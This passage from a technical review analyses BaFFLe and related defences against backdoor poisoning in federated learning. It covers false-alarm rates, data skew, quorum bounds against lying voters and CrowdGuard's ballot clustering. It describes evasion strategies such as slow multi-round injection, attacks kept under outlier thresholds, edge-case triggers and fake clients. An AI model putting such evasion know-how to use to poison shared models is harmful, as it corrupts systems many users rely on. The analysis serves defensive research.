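Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested BaFFLe more widely in *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis*, using three image datasets and two text datasets, usually with ten clients. A pattern added to an image or a word added to a text triggered the backdoor. They ran BaFFLe with its recommended quorum of five.

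When 40% of the clients attacked round after round, BaFFLe reduced the average backdoor accuracy from 82% to 56% on evenly divided data, and from 71% to 46% on skewed data. Individual results ranged from 3% to 98%. Zhang and colleagues call this performance unstable. They explain that BaFFLe relies on changes in prediction errors, which are small when the attacker preserves accuracy on the validation data, as in their image tests.

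The next table adds results for two other image patterns and for a larger text experiment. The Yahoo Answers task sorts questions into ten topics, and the row shown is for 20 clients, 40% of them malicious. All figures are backdoor accuracies in per cent.

| Test | Even data, no defence | Even data, BaFFLe | Skewed data, no defence | Skewed data, BaFFLe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, copyright logo | 60.2 | 23.6 | 17.0 | 1.3 |
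| MNIST, Apple logo | 83.8 | 29.2 | 36.3 | 13.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, copyright logo | 52.9 | 7.0 | 38.3 | 9.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Apple logo | 79.7 | 48.1 | 50.7 | 42.7 |
| Yahoo Answers, added word | 99.7 | 9.7 | 99.7 | 2.4 |

BaFFLe did best on Yahoo Answers, where any client could have noticed the attack. Without a defence, main-task accuracy fell to 10.5%, about what guessing among ten topics would achieve. With BaFFLe, accuracy stayed at around 50%. The difference between the text and image results therefore supports Zhang and colleagues' explanation that client voting works reliably only when an attack damages ordinary performance.

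The objections to CrowdGuard's re-test apply more strongly here. Zhang and colleagues were also proposing a rival method, and their models were only 10 to 30 rounds old. In the image tests with repeated attacks, the clients' history covered ten rounds from the very start of training, when the model changes quickly.

The repeated attacks reveal a weakness that would remain in a mature model. BaFFLe's main experiment counted each attempt separately, but an attacker who can try again needs only one success. If attempts are independent, a defence that misses 10% of them has a 65% chance of letting at least one through in ten tries.

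In the rival method, the server runs 100 clean examples per class through each client's model and measures how differently the model responds to each pair of examples. It then uses the local outlier factor, as BaFFLe does, to find clients with unusual response patterns. The method identified every malicious client in tests with green cars, racing stripes and striped walls. It also did so when the attackers kept their updates close to honest ones. Zhang and colleagues found that this restriction made the models' behaviour deviate more.

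So those backdoors did leave traces on clean data, in the model's outputs as well as its hidden layers. FLShield's results support this, since measuring loss exposed many more malicious updates than counting correct answers did. Like the method above, FLShield examines updates before they merge, when the traces are strongest. BaFFLe counts errors, so it misses drops in confidence that don't change the model's answer. It could switch to loss without changing its voting protocol, but its clients would still be looking for the traces in an average.

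### Backdoors on rare inputs

In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) studied what they call edge-case backdoors, which affect inputs that a model would normally classify correctly but that hardly ever occur in training or test data. Their examples include one airline's planes, an unusual handwriting style and people in traditional Cretan costume. An input x belongs to a p-edge-case set if its probability under the distribution of ordinary data is at most p, for a small positive p.

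A client is unlikely to have such an input. If one picture in 10,000 belongs to the set, ten clients with 450 pictures each have a 64% chance of holding none between them, and a single such picture would probably change only one vote. BaFFLe relies instead on the backdoor's side effects on other inputs, but these may be small too. To relabel a common kind of car, a network has to alter its response to features that many cars share. But few pictures in anyone's data closely resemble an unusual costume, so relabelling it may cause few other errors.

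Rarity did not hide the backdoor in BaFFLe's experiment, however. No validating client had a picture of a car in front of a striped wall, yet the voters noticed the attack, perhaps because the attacker replaced the whole model at once. Wang and colleagues planted their backdoors without such an abrupt replacement. Their attacker controlled 0.5–1% of the clients and in some cases changed only those clients' training data. These attacks defeated noise, limits on the size of updates and rules such as Krum, none of which involves clients testing the model.

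They also proved that detecting a backdoor is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method can work on every possible model unless a large family of problems with no known efficient solution turns out to have one. Backdoors in practice may still be detectable, because a worst-case proof can rest on models that no attacker would produce by training. Another result is more relevant to clean-data errors. If small changes to an input can fool a model, then under mild conditions a change to its weights can plant a backdoor, and the size of that change is at most a constant times the size of the change to the input. A backdoor therefore doesn't always require a large change to the model, though the constant varies from case to case and may be large.

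### Backdoors that respond to an added pattern

When the trigger is a pattern that the attacker adds, clean images don't contain it. The network can learn to respond to the pattern without changing how it classifies other images, so clean-data errors need not change in any particular class. Training on poisoned examples can still cause incidental errors on clean data, but these may be few and may occur in any class. The logo results above are consistent with this explanation.

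Research on the attacks adds little direct evidence. Lian and colleagues reviewed 19 studies in which several clients plant a backdoor together, usually by dividing a pattern among themselves. The defences named in these studies are mostly server-side methods such as Krum and FLAME. BaFFLe is not among them, although one study gives only the number of defences (15) and not their names.

The review suggests that an undetected backdoor may not fade quickly. In one attack, backdoor accuracy after 120 clean rounds was still 99.5% on MNIST, 79.5% on CIFAR-10 and 57.8% on a set of traffic signs. That is six times as long as BaFFLe's look-back window, so by then every model in the history would contain the backdoor. It is hard to tell how typical this persistence is, because 12 of the 19 studies did not report what happened after the attack stopped.

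### Slow injection

Testing only the merged model works well against an attacker who divides one round's work among several clients, but it does not address one who spreads the work over many rounds.

In the invented example of a client with 500 pictures, the client voted to reject a model that mistook seven more cars for birds than the previous model had, but accepted one that mistook only one more. Suppose that each of seven successive models makes one more such mistake than the last. The client compares each model only with the one before it, and no single change is unusual, so it accepts all seven. It ends up with a model it would have rejected if all seven mistakes had appeared at once. The small malicious changes also enter the history and become part of what the client treats as normal.

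Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, make a related argument about defences that look for outlying updates. They measure an attack by δ, the expected distance between poisoned and honest updates. Any such defence must accept some updates for the model to learn, so there is a value of δ below which a poisoned update gets through. Attacks built on this theory broke 13 defences with at most four malicious clients out of 20, and sometimes with one. Their attacker sees all the honest updates before sending its own, which a real attacker usually couldn't do. The theory concerns distances between updates, but the same reasoning applies to error rates, because a client that tolerates the normal variation from honest training must also tolerate a malicious change of the same size.

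An attacker who goes slowly needs several clients or a lot of time, because each client takes part only occasionally and honest training weakens the backdoor in between. More time can partly make up for having fewer clients. In one experiment by Lian and colleagues, a single attacker who contributed four times came within 6.1 percentage points of the backdoor accuracy that four attackers achieved, although that set-up used scaled-up updates.

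BaFFLe's clients could partly close this gap by also comparing the new model with one from several hundred rounds earlier. Honest training should have reduced errors since then, so a class with a higher error rate would be suspicious. This would require a test that distinguishes improvement from decline, which the local outlier factor does not. The comparison would also miss a slow backdoor that does not change errors on clean data.

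Fenaux and colleagues suggest a different remedy, in which the server briefly retrains the global model on a small clean dataset after averaging. This tends to remove weakly planted backdoors. They added outlier detection for strong ones, and their three best combinations withstood every attack they tried. Client voting might replace outlier detection for catching sudden changes, since voting and retraining both need only the merged model. The server would still have to find clean data. In the experiments it often had 2,000 images, nearly as many as the average client.

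### An experiment that could settle the dispute

The existing tests vary too many things at once. BaFFLe passed when tested on a mature model with one backdoor per dataset and an abrupt attack, but it failed in re-tests that used young models and different attacks. *BackFed* used standardised settings and found previously hidden failures in leading defences, especially when clients take part realistically and attackers adapt their triggers.

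A better experiment would start from one set of mature models. Researchers would plant backdoors in copies of them, using common features, rare inputs and added patterns as triggers. They would test each kind of backdoor both when planted in a single round and when planted over many. Some attackers would have one client's data and others far more. The researchers would then compare each poisoned model with its predecessor on a large set of clean images that no attacker had seen, and count the changed predictions in each class. They would make the same comparison for rounds without an attack.

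An especially important control is to have a client, in some runs, replace the global model with an honestly trained one, using the same scaling as an attacker but no poisoned data. If BaFFLe's clients reject that model as often as a backdoored one, they are detecting the replacement rather than the backdoor.

If clean and poisoned rounds still looked alike on, say, 10,000 pictures, Rieger and colleagues would be right about error counts, and neither more voters nor a better threshold would help. If the rounds differed clearly on 10,000 pictures but not on 450, the intuition behind BaFFLe would be sound, and its clients would need more data or a more sensitive measure, such as loss. The test also needs more attacks, because a defence has to catch 59 out of 59 to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5% of attacks of a given kind.

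## What skewed data does to honest votes

Skewed data can mislead an honest voter in two ways, and clients A and B from the earlier example show both. Each client has 500 pictures. Client A's include 143 cars and 25 frogs, while client B's include 3 cars and 134 frogs.

Suppose the ten clients who train in a round without an attack have many pictures of ships and hardly any of frogs. The new global model gets better at classifying ships but misclassifies 12% of frogs, up from 8%. Client A will probably find one more mistake among its frogs, and client B about five. If client B's error counts usually change by only one or two pictures, it will raise a false alarm by voting to reject the model.

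Now suppose that a backdoor makes the model misclassify 20% of cars instead of 10%. Client A should find about 14 more mistakes. Client B, which has three cars, has a 73% chance of finding no new mistakes (0.9³, if one car in ten becomes a new mistake), so it will probably approve the model and miss the attack. Even if the model got all three cars wrong, that would be a smaller change than the five frogs in the clean round.

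### Why a clean round can damage a class

In *Preservation of the Global Knowledge by Not-True Distillation in Federated Learning*, Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2021) studied how a clean global model's accuracy changes from round to round. They divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients, ten of whom trained in each round. When the classes were spread evenly across clients, the model did about equally well on every class throughout. When the data was strongly skewed (a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1), its accuracy on a class it had just handled well often dropped sharply in the next round.

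They traced these drops to local training. If p_c is the share of a client's pictures that belong to class c, and there are C classes, they built a second, roughly opposite mix in which class c has the share

(1 − p_c) / (C − 1)

Cars make up 28.6% of client A's pictures and 7.9% of the opposite mix, while airplanes make up 2.4% and 10.8%. After local training, the clients' models did better on their own mixes and much worse on the opposite ones. Researchers call this forgetting, and averaging the models did not undo it.

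In *Towards Fast and Stable Federated Learning* (2023), a client's model forgot a minor class about as badly whether the client had ten pictures of it, five or none. *Flashback* (2024) describes a second kind of forgetting, in which averaging the clients' updates produces a global model that does worse on a class than the local models did.

So client B is right to report that the model is worse at recognizing frogs, and its only error is to suspect an attack.

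Siren's alarms may have a related problem, since its clients compare the global model with their own last model. In an example from *Learning Critically* (2025), the global model did much worse than a client's own model on the two classes that made up most of that client's data. A Siren client would test both models on data skewed in this way, so skew alone could set off its alarm.

### How many voters can see the damage

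BaFFLe's main experiments used a single level of skew, a Dirichlet parameter of 0.9. The next table shows how quickly voters run short of useful pictures as this parameter falls. It assumes 100 clients with an average of 500 CIFAR-10 pictures each, and counts a voter as able to judge a class if the voter has at least five pictures of that class. This threshold is generous, because a strict statistical test needs at least five new mistakes to detect a change.

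| Dirichlet parameter | Clients with fewer than five pictures of a given class | Rounds in which fewer than five of ten voters can judge that class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 38% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 66% | 77% |

At 0.1, a backdoor that damaged only one class would usually get past a quorum of five, even if every voter who could see the damage objected. To catch it, voters would need to notice side effects in other classes, which a careful attack might not cause.

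### BaFFLe's false alarms

With a look-back window of 20 and a quorum of five, Andreina and colleagues measured these false-alarm rates, in per cent of clean models:

| Data | Server's share of the data | Clients vote | Server alone | Clients and server vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 2.1 | 11.4 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 2.9 | 19.3 | 4.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 2.9 | 13.6 | 2.9 |
| FEMNIST | About 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
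| FEMNIST | About 0.5% | 0 | 2.9 | 0 |
| FEMNIST | About 0.1% | 0 | 17.9 | 0 |

These rates are all multiples of 1/140, which suggests 28 clean rounds in each of five runs. If so, the client voters rejected 11 of 420 clean CIFAR-10 models, and the server alone rejected 62. The difference is too large to be chance. The voters' true rate of rejecting clean models is probably between 1% and 5%.

More data did not clearly help the server on CIFAR-10. Its false-alarm rate was 13.6% with 500 pictures and 11.4% with 5,000. This makes sense if the threshold is the main cause, because a larger test set makes the old scores less noisy as well as the new one. On FEMNIST, however, the server's false alarms disappeared as its share of the data grew.

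The FEMNIST voters raised no false alarms, even when three objections were enough to reject a model. Perhaps they had too little data to see any change. A FEMNIST client has about 200 pictures on average, and a mature model may make exactly the same mistakes on them round after round. The local outlier factor would then stay at 1, and under BaFFLe's rule a client objects only if the score is above the recent average.

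### Ten voters, one model

If each of ten voters objects to a clean model with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least five objections is

P = Σ C(10, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 5 to 10

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of ten. The server's false-alarm rate can stand in for p, since the server ran the same local test. With p = 0.114, five or more voters object in about 0.3% of clean rounds. With p = 0.193, they do so in about 2.8%. A quorum can therefore turn ten unreliable testers into a fairly reliable one.

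The measured rates are higher than this calculation predicts. At the server's rate for each of the three data splits, independent voters would have rejected about five of the 420 clean models, but the actual voters rejected 11. The fairest comparison is the split in which the server held about as much data as one client. In that split, p was 0.136, which predicts false alarms in 0.6% of rounds, but the voters raised them in 2.9%. The evidence is weak because that difference is only four false alarms instead of the predicted one.

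The votes are not independent, because all ten clients judge the same model. If the last round's training made the model worse at recognizing frogs, every voter with many frog images has a reason to object. Suppose that in one clean round out of 20, the mix of trainers is so lopsided that each voter objects with probability 50%, while in the other rounds the probability is 11.7%. The average is still 13.6%, but five or more voters now object in 3.4% of clean rounds, compared with 0.6% if the votes were independent.

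Adding voters does little to fix this. With 100 voters and a quorum of 50, there would almost never be a false alarm if each voter erred independently 13.6% of the time. But in the lopsided rounds, about half of the voters would still object, and the server would reject about 2.7% of clean models overall.

The server is also an imperfect stand-in for a voter. Client datasets are skewed, which may make a client's error rates fluctuate more than the server's. On the other hand, when the server decides alone, every model it rejects stays out of the history, which removes high scores from the average and makes the next false alarm more likely. A client's high score stays in the history if the other voters accept the model. Andreina and colleagues do not report false-alarm rates for single clients, which would show how much of the gap comes from shared causes.

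### A threshold at the average

A BaFFLe client objects if the new model's outlier score is higher than the mean of recent scores. With a window of 20, that mean covers five scores. Suppose nobody attacks and all six scores come from the same distribution. If that distribution is symmetric, the new score will exceed the mean of the other five about half the time. But outlier scores tend to cluster near 1, with a few much higher values that pull the mean up. If the part above 1 follows an exponential distribution, a standard model for such data, the new score exceeds the mean of the other five with probability (5/6)⁵, or about 40%.

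Zhang and colleagues found much the same with a different defence, Spectral, in which the server flags every client whose update scores above average on a measure of oddness. In their tests without attackers, Spectral flagged 30% to 60% of the honest clients, and 40% on average. Their own method also uses the local outlier factor, but with a usual threshold of 1.5 and a further safeguard for rounds without attackers. It flagged one honest client in one of the 30 attack-free settings and none in the others.

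If BaFFLe's voters objected to 40% of clean models independently, a quorum of five would reject 37% of them. The measured rejection rate is under 3%, so the voters must have objected far less often than the rule suggests. Andreina and colleagues do not discuss this gap. Repeated scores of exactly 1 might explain part of it. Their software may also have applied a slightly different rule from the one they describe, since the published pseudocode appears to contain an error at this step.

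Even at the rates the server achieved, a single objection is weak evidence that a model is poisoned. Suppose an attacker strikes in one round out of 100, and a voter objects to every poisoned model and to 13.6% of clean ones. Only 7% of that voter's objections would be correct. If the vote had a false-alarm rate of 2.9%, about 26% of the models it rejected would be poisoned. A client that refused to train based on its own test alone, as in Siren, would usually be refusing a clean model.

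### Is skew an asset?

Andreina and colleagues count skew as an advantage because an attacker cannot predict the voters' data. But the server cannot see that data either, so it does not know which voters can judge the class under attack. The differences between clients also add noise to the clean rounds that voters use for comparison. Whether the advantage outweighs the noise depends on the degree of skew. Andreina and colleagues did not test this by repeating their experiments with evenly distributed data.

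Zhang and colleagues re-tested BaFFLe on young models and found that it lowered backdoor accuracy about as much on skewed data as on even data. They used the same parameter of 0.9, so mild skew seems to make little difference. However, their attackers did not tailor updates to pass BaFFLe's test, and unpredictable data should help most against attackers who do.

### Stronger skew

Most of the evidence on stronger skew concerns defences that inspect updates on the server. *Coward* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examined the updates of 100 CIFAR-10 clients, one of them an attacker, at a Dirichlet parameter of 0.3. The attacker's updates were slightly smaller than most honest ones, and their direction was unremarkable. Honest clients with large and variable updates looked more suspicious, and detectors misjudged them more often. *Coward* concludes that skew undermines passive detection, its term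 for searching for outliers without intervening in training.

The proposed alternative is for the server to plant a harmless backdoor of its own in the global model. A second backdoor tends to suppress an earlier one, so if a client's training erases the server's backdoor, the client is probably malicious. This check requires the server to see each local model.

Recent server-side defences still reject many honest updates. FedMAST (*Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, 2026) held backdoor accuracy to about 2% at Dirichlet parameters from 0.3 to 0.7, but wrongly flagged 24% to 29% of honest updates. The errors fell mainly on a few clients with unusual data, and the five worst affected had a combined false-positive rate of 82% to 93%. In *FedSurrogate*, Abacha, Teo and colleagues (2026) report false-positive rates below 10% for their method and 31% to 32% for the nearest comparably effective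 one.

These rates count honest updates, while BaFFLe's rate counts rejected rounds, so the two are not comparable. Voting avoids the problem that Li and colleagues describe because BaFFLe's clients never compare updates with each other. An honest client with unusual data can still take part, and its update's effect on the average matters only if it changes the error rates that voters measure.

Strong skew could still harm the vote, though perhaps more through missed attacks than false alarms. If a clean model's accuracy on frogs regularly swings up and down, the history includes those swings, which prevents some false alarms but also makes a backdoor harder to detect. Lee and colleagues did not run a defence, so their experiment shows only that the swings exist. It also lasted only 200 rounds, whereas BaFFLe's main tests began after 10,000.

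The best evidence that client testing can work under strong skew comes from CrowdGuard, whose clients test local models before the server merges them. Rieger and colleagues ran one test with 20 honest clients, 40% of whom had the same main class, and the clients did not reject any model. But these clients examined the network's hidden layers and compared each model with others from the same round, so the result does not apply to a vote based on error counts and a history.

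A change in a voter's own data over time does little harm in itself, because BaFFLe's clients run the old and new models on the same pictures. A change in which clients train can do more harm. If European phones train during the European night and American phones some hours later, the global model may drift back and forth each day. A window of 20 short rounds might cover only the European part of the cycle, and the first American rounds would then look suspicious. The clients' data stayed fixed in BaFFLe's experiments and in the re-tests, so nobody has measured how often this would happen.

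### Choosing voters by their data

BaFFLe's server could ask clients which classes they have enough pictures of, as Zhao and colleagues do, and make sure several voters can judge each class. Even at a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, about a third of the clients have at least five pictures of a given class, so the server would usually find enough voters.

This gives up some of the unpredictability that Andreina and colleagues value. If only six clients have many pictures of a rare class, an attacker who knows the rule can guess which clients will judge that class. Clients also have to reveal something about their data, and the server has to rely on what they report.

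### Reports and abstentions by class

BaFFLe's clients already count errors class by class, but each sends the server only one vote on the whole model. If three clients object because of errors on images of frogs and two because of errors on images of ships, the server counts five objections and discards the model, although no more than three of them concern the same class. If clients named the class they objected to, the server could discard a model only when enough of them named the same one.

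FLShield's experiments support reporting by class. Kabir and colleagues divided the testers into ten groups, with half of each tester's pictures coming from its group's main class. When testers reported the change in loss for each class, reports from different groups (average distance 0.0128) were almost as similar as reports from the same group (0.0126). When they reported one overall figure per model, the groups visibly disagreed. But the other half of each tester's pictures came from the remaining classes, so the experiments did not test testers who lack a class altogether.

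FLShield's testers leave a class blank in their reports if they have too few pictures of it. The server then estimates the missing values from the other reports before it looks for dishonest ones. This keeps the reports comparable, but an estimated value adds no evidence. If only one tester has pictures of deer, the verdict on deer still depends on that tester.

Abstaining would not help under BaFFLe's present rule, because the server treats a missing vote as approval. The quorum would have to depend on how many voters can judge each class. If four voters have enough examples of cars, two objections about cars might suffice. Suppose that each voter's 13.6% chance of a false alarm is spread evenly over ten classes, or about 1.5% per class. With four independent voters for each class and a quorum of two, the server would reject about 1.2% of clean models, against 0.6% for the ordinary vote.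 The extra rejections seem a reasonable tradeoff for being able to catch a backdoor that only four voters can detect.

But this does not help when a clean round really has damaged one class. All the voters with many frog images would agree that the model had become worse at recognizing frogs, and a vote by class would make a false alarm more likely.

### Steadier training and a later start

The server could reduce such damage by training with more clients per round, or by choosing clients whose combined data covers every class. Lee and colleagues instead change the local training. Each client trains its model on the correct labels as usual, but also trains it to match the relative probabilities that the global model assigns to the wrong labels. For a picture of a dog, the client's model learns to keep the global model's ratio between the probabilities of "cat" and "truck". This helps the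 client's model retain what it has learned about classes missing from the client's data.

A backdoor should be easier to notice when clean rounds are steadier. But a method designed to prevent forgetting might also help a backdoor survive once it is in the global model. Lee and colleagues did not study attacks, so both effects are guesses.

BaFFLe addresses this by delaying the voting. However, Andreina and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate for the experiment that began from scratch, so it is unclear how many clean models the voters rejected while the global model was still settling.

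Waiting for the model to mature helps with the rapid changes of early training, but it may not help much with skew. A mature model still learns from a different group of clients in each round, and if those clients have few frog images, it can get worse at recognizing frogs. These swings in accuracy should shrink if the server or the clients take smaller steps late in training, but smaller steps slow learning from new data. Skewed data also tends to delay maturity, which leaves the model unguarded for longer.

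## How many lying voters a quorum can withstand

Malicious voters can reject clean models to stall training or approve poisoned ones to protect a backdoor. Honest voters can make the same errors by mistake, so the number of malicious voters a vote can withstand depends on how reliable the honest voters are as well as on the quorum.

### The bound

Suppose n clients vote and m of them lie. An honest voter objects to a clean model with probability α, the false-alarm rate, and to a poisoned one with probability β, the detection rate.

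If the model is clean, all m liars object, and on average α(n − m) honest voters join them by mistake. The total must stay below the quorum, q. If the model is poisoned, the liars approve it, and on average only β(n − m) honest voters object. That number must reach q. A safe quorum therefore needs

m + α(n − m) < q ≤ β(n − m)

Some value of q can satisfy both conditions only if the left-hand side is smaller than the right-hand side, which means

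m/n < (β − α) / (1 + β − α)

These conditions apply to expected votes, so individual rounds can still go wrong even when the conditions hold. The next table shows the largest share of liars the formula allows. The 13.6% is the false-alarm rate of BaFFLe's server when it tested models alone with about one client's share of the data.

| Honest detection rate | Limit with no false alarms | Limit with 13.6% false alarms |
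|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 46% |
| 70% | 41% | 36% |
| 50% | 33% | 27% |
| 30% | 23% | 14% |

The usual assumption of an honest majority is enough only if honest voters never make mistakes.

Kailkhura, Han and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data*, studied the same kind of vote among sensors that report whether they have detected a signal. They found that liars must make up half of the sensors before the reports become worthless, however unreliable the honest sensors are. This limit is higher than it would be if the liars knew the truth, because each liar can only reverse its own reading, which may be wrong. They criticise earlier work for assuming that liars know the truth, which they consider unrealistic for sensors. The assumption is realistic in federated learning, because an attacker knows whether it has just sent a poisoned update.

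### Three liars in ten

Andreina and colleagues estimate that BaFFLe can tolerate fewer than 3.33 malicious clients among ten voters. They base this on a worst case of five wrong verdicts out of ten in their adaptive attacks. With α = 0 and β = 0.5, the formula above gives the same limit, 10 × 0.5/1.5 = 3.33.

That suggests BaFFLe can cope with three liars. But a quorum has to be a whole number:

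| Liars among ten voters | Condition | Quorums that work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 < q ≤ 5 | 1 to 5 |
| 1 | 1 < q ≤ 4.5 | 2, 3 or 4 |
| 2 | 2 < q ≤ 4 | 3 or 4 |
| 3 | 3 < q ≤ 3.5 | None |

The vote can therefore withstand at most two liars, and only with a quorum of three or four. BaFFLe's default quorum of five cannot withstand even one at this detection rate, because nine honest voters would raise only 4.5 objections on average.

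This is hard to see in the paper because the symbol ρ has two senses. Andreina and colleagues introduce ρ as the share of honest clients who judge wrongly, but in the inequality that follows they use it as the share who judge correctly. They also assume there that honest clients misjudge clean models as often as poisoned ones. In the results section, ρ is again the share who judge wrongly, and only mistakes about poisoned models count. If 40% of honest voters are wrong, the limit is 3.75 liars in the results section but 1.67 under the earlier inequality. If half are wrong, the limits are 3.33 and zero. The paper's rule for setting the quorum, q = ρ(n − m) in the notation used here, also gives a quorum of five at ρ = 0.5 only if m is zero.

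Even the limit of two lying voters may be optimistic. One adaptive attack got past the client voters at the default quorum, so at most four of the ten objected to it. If honest voters raise false alarms 13.6% of the time, a quorum of three no longer works against two liars, and four is the only quorum left.

### The quorum sweep

Andreina and colleagues tried every quorum from three to nine. On CIFAR-10, the share of missed attacks fell sharply towards zero as they lowered the quorum from nine to seven, and lowering it further raised false alarms slightly. On FEMNIST, the quorum made no difference. They recommend a quorum between five and seven.

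In the reported experiments, one malicious client submits the poisoned updates, and all the validating clients report their findings honestly. The recommended range therefore balances two kinds of error by honest voters, and the figure of 3.33 is an untested calculation.

The sweep suggests that honest voters did much better against ordinary attacks than against the worst adaptive one. For ten independent voters to produce seven objections in 95% of cases, each must detect the attack about 85% of the time. At that detection rate, with 13.6% false alarms, the bound implies that a quorum of five can withstand four liars. The default quorum is therefore a sensible choice against ordinary attacks. A quorum of seven is riskier because four liars can then protect any backdoor, even if all six honest voters object.

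If a missing vote counts as approval, a phone that loses its connection has the same effect as a liar protecting a backdoor, so the quorum can withstand fewer liars. With three phones offline and two liars, all five remaining voters would have to object to reach a quorum of five.

### From expected votes to actual ones

With two liars and eight honest voters, a quorum of four satisfies the bound at a detection rate of 50%. The honest voters cast four objections to a poisoned model on average, but the number varies between rounds. If they vote independently, at least four of them object to only 64% of poisoned models. If the liars object to clean models instead, two false alarms from honest voters are enough to have a clean model discarded. At a false-alarm rate of 13.6%, this happens 30% of the time.

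The next table does the same calculation for BaFFLe's default quorum of five.

| Liars among ten voters | Clean models discarded if the liars object | Honest detection rate needed to catch 95% of poisoned models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 70% |
| 1 | 2.4% | 75% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 81% |
| 3 | 24% | 87% |
| 4 | 58% | 94% |

Two lying voters cannot reach the quorum by themselves, but they make false rejections about 14 times as common. The real figures would probably be worse, because honest voters judging the same model tend to make the same mistakes.

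### The luck of the draw

An attacker doesn't control who votes. The server draws the voters at random, so the number of liars changes from round to round. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious and the server picks ten, the probability of picking exactly k malicious ones is

P(k) = C(20, k) × C(80, 10 − k) / C(100, 10)

where C(a, b) again counts the ways to choose b from a. This is the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. Adding up the terms from five to ten gives 2.5%. In about one round in 40, the liars can therefore have a clean model discarded without help from any honest voter. In 0.4% of rounds there are at least six liars, which leaves too few honest voters to reach a quorum of five.

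Smaller groups of liars cause more of the damage because they occur far more often. If the liars always object to clean models, the vote discards about 16% of clean models on average, given the honest voters' false-alarm rate used above. If the liars always approve poisoned models and honest voters detect 85% of them, about 6% of attacks get through. An attacker who tried ten times would have a 45% chance of succeeding at least once, and secure aggregation would hide who sent the failed attempts.

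A larger committee is less likely to contain a disproportionate share of liars. In the next table, 20 of the 100 clients are still malicious. The last column gives the probability that the committee contains too many liars for any quorum to satisfy the bound, assuming honest voters detect half of the attacks and raise no false alarms.

| Voters | Half or more are malicious | Too many liars for any quorum |
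|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5% | 32% |
| 20 | 0.06% | 6.4% |
| 30 | 0.0004% | 3.1% |
| 50 | Impossible | 0.04% |

A committee of ten voters cannot withstand three or more liars, and the server draws that many in almost a third of rounds. Sizing the committee only to avoid a malicious majority would overlook most of this risk.

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) uses a general formula that explains why the two columns fall at such different speeds. If b is the share of malicious clients in the population and a is a larger share that would be dangerous in a committee of n, the chance of reaching a is at most

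exp(−nD), with D = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))

For b = 0.2, D is 0.223 if a is a half but only 0.049 if a is a third, so adding ten voters divides the upper limit on the risk by about nine in the first case and by only 1.6 in the second. If b is above the dangerous share, a larger committee makes failure more likely, because its make-up will more closely match the population's.

Committees must be much larger when the malicious share of the population is closer to the share that would make a committee unsafe. *An Efficient and Robust Committee Structure for Sharding Blockchain* (2021) considers 4,000 computers, a third of them malicious. A committee of 240 drawn from them is at least half malicious less than 2.8 times in 100 million draws. *NOMAI* (2026) extends the calculation to federated learning with several separate committees, all of which must be safe at once.

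### Fake clients

All of this assumes that the attacker controls a fixed share of the population. In an open system, the attacker may be able to register more clients, and Andreina and colleagues call federated learning "inherently permissionless". In the example above, 20 more fake clients would raise the attacker's share from a fifth to a third, and 60 would raise it to half.

Kabir and colleagues assume such an attacker in FLShield. The attacker gives each fake client realistic data and replaces it after one attack, so the server gains little by banning it. Hospitals that know one another can keep fake members out. A phone app with millions of users needs to make accounts expensive to create, for instance by tying each one to a physical device, because otherwise the result of the vote depends on how many accounts each side has.

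A trusted execution environment can prove that a client ran the right test, but a malicious client can still corrupt its vote by giving the test false data, as Rieger and colleagues acknowledge.

### Sorting whole ballots

CrowdGuard's voters judge every local model in the round, so each ballot is a list of verdicts rather than a single yes or no. Lying voters can change the outcome only by submitting ballots that differ from the honest ones, and the server can compare ballots to look for those differences.

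The server first sorts the ballots into two clusters by similarity and discards the smaller one. It then groups the remaining ballots with DBSCAN, a method that joins nearby points, using a distance setting so small that only identical ballots join. The largest group's ballot becomes the final verdict on all the models.

The first stage should remove liars who vote very differently from everyone else. The second should outvote liars whose votes resemble honest ones, and also removes scattered honest mistakes. Rieger and colleagues compared the full method with a simple majority vote and with each stage alone, using 11 honest clients and nine malicious ones. The figures are the percentages of poisoned models each method caught.

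| Votes | Simple majority | First stage alone | Second stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the main experiment | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Liars approve everything, one honest voter misses a poisoned model | 88.9 | 88.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Liars approve everything, two honest voters each miss one | 77.8 | 77.8 | 0 | 100 |
| As in the main experiment, but two voters reject a clean model | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
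| Some liars approve everything, others reject everything | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

No method rejected a clean model. The simple majority fails because 11 honest votes are the smallest possible majority of 20, so one mistaken honest vote lets a poisoned model through. The second stage alone can withstand one mistake, because ten identical honest ballots still outnumber the liars' nine, but a second mistake ties them at nine each. With both stages, the server discards the liars' ballots before the second stage.

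Liars who vote honestly on every model except one would be harder to remove. Rieger and colleagues argue that the second stage handles them, but the comparison doesn't include this case. Suppose the first stage discards one badly mistaken honest ballot and keeps all the liars' ballots. That leaves ten honest ballots against nine coordinated ones, and one more mistake produces a tie.

The second stage also becomes more fragile as the number of models grows. If an honest voter has a 1% chance of misjudging each model, 82% of honest ballots will be entirely correct with 20 models, but only 37% with 100. CrowdGuard's voters made almost no mistakes in its experiments, so this weakness did not appear.

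The method depends on an honest majority among the voters. If every client votes, as in the main experiments, an honest majority of clients is enough. If the server picks only some of them, the voters can have a malicious majority by chance even when most clients are honest. Rieger and colleagues calculate that with 1,000 clients and a small malicious share, this is very unlikely even with fewer than 50 voters. But if 45% of the clients are malicious, a group of 50 voters has a malicious majority about 19% of the time.

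### Filtering numerical reports

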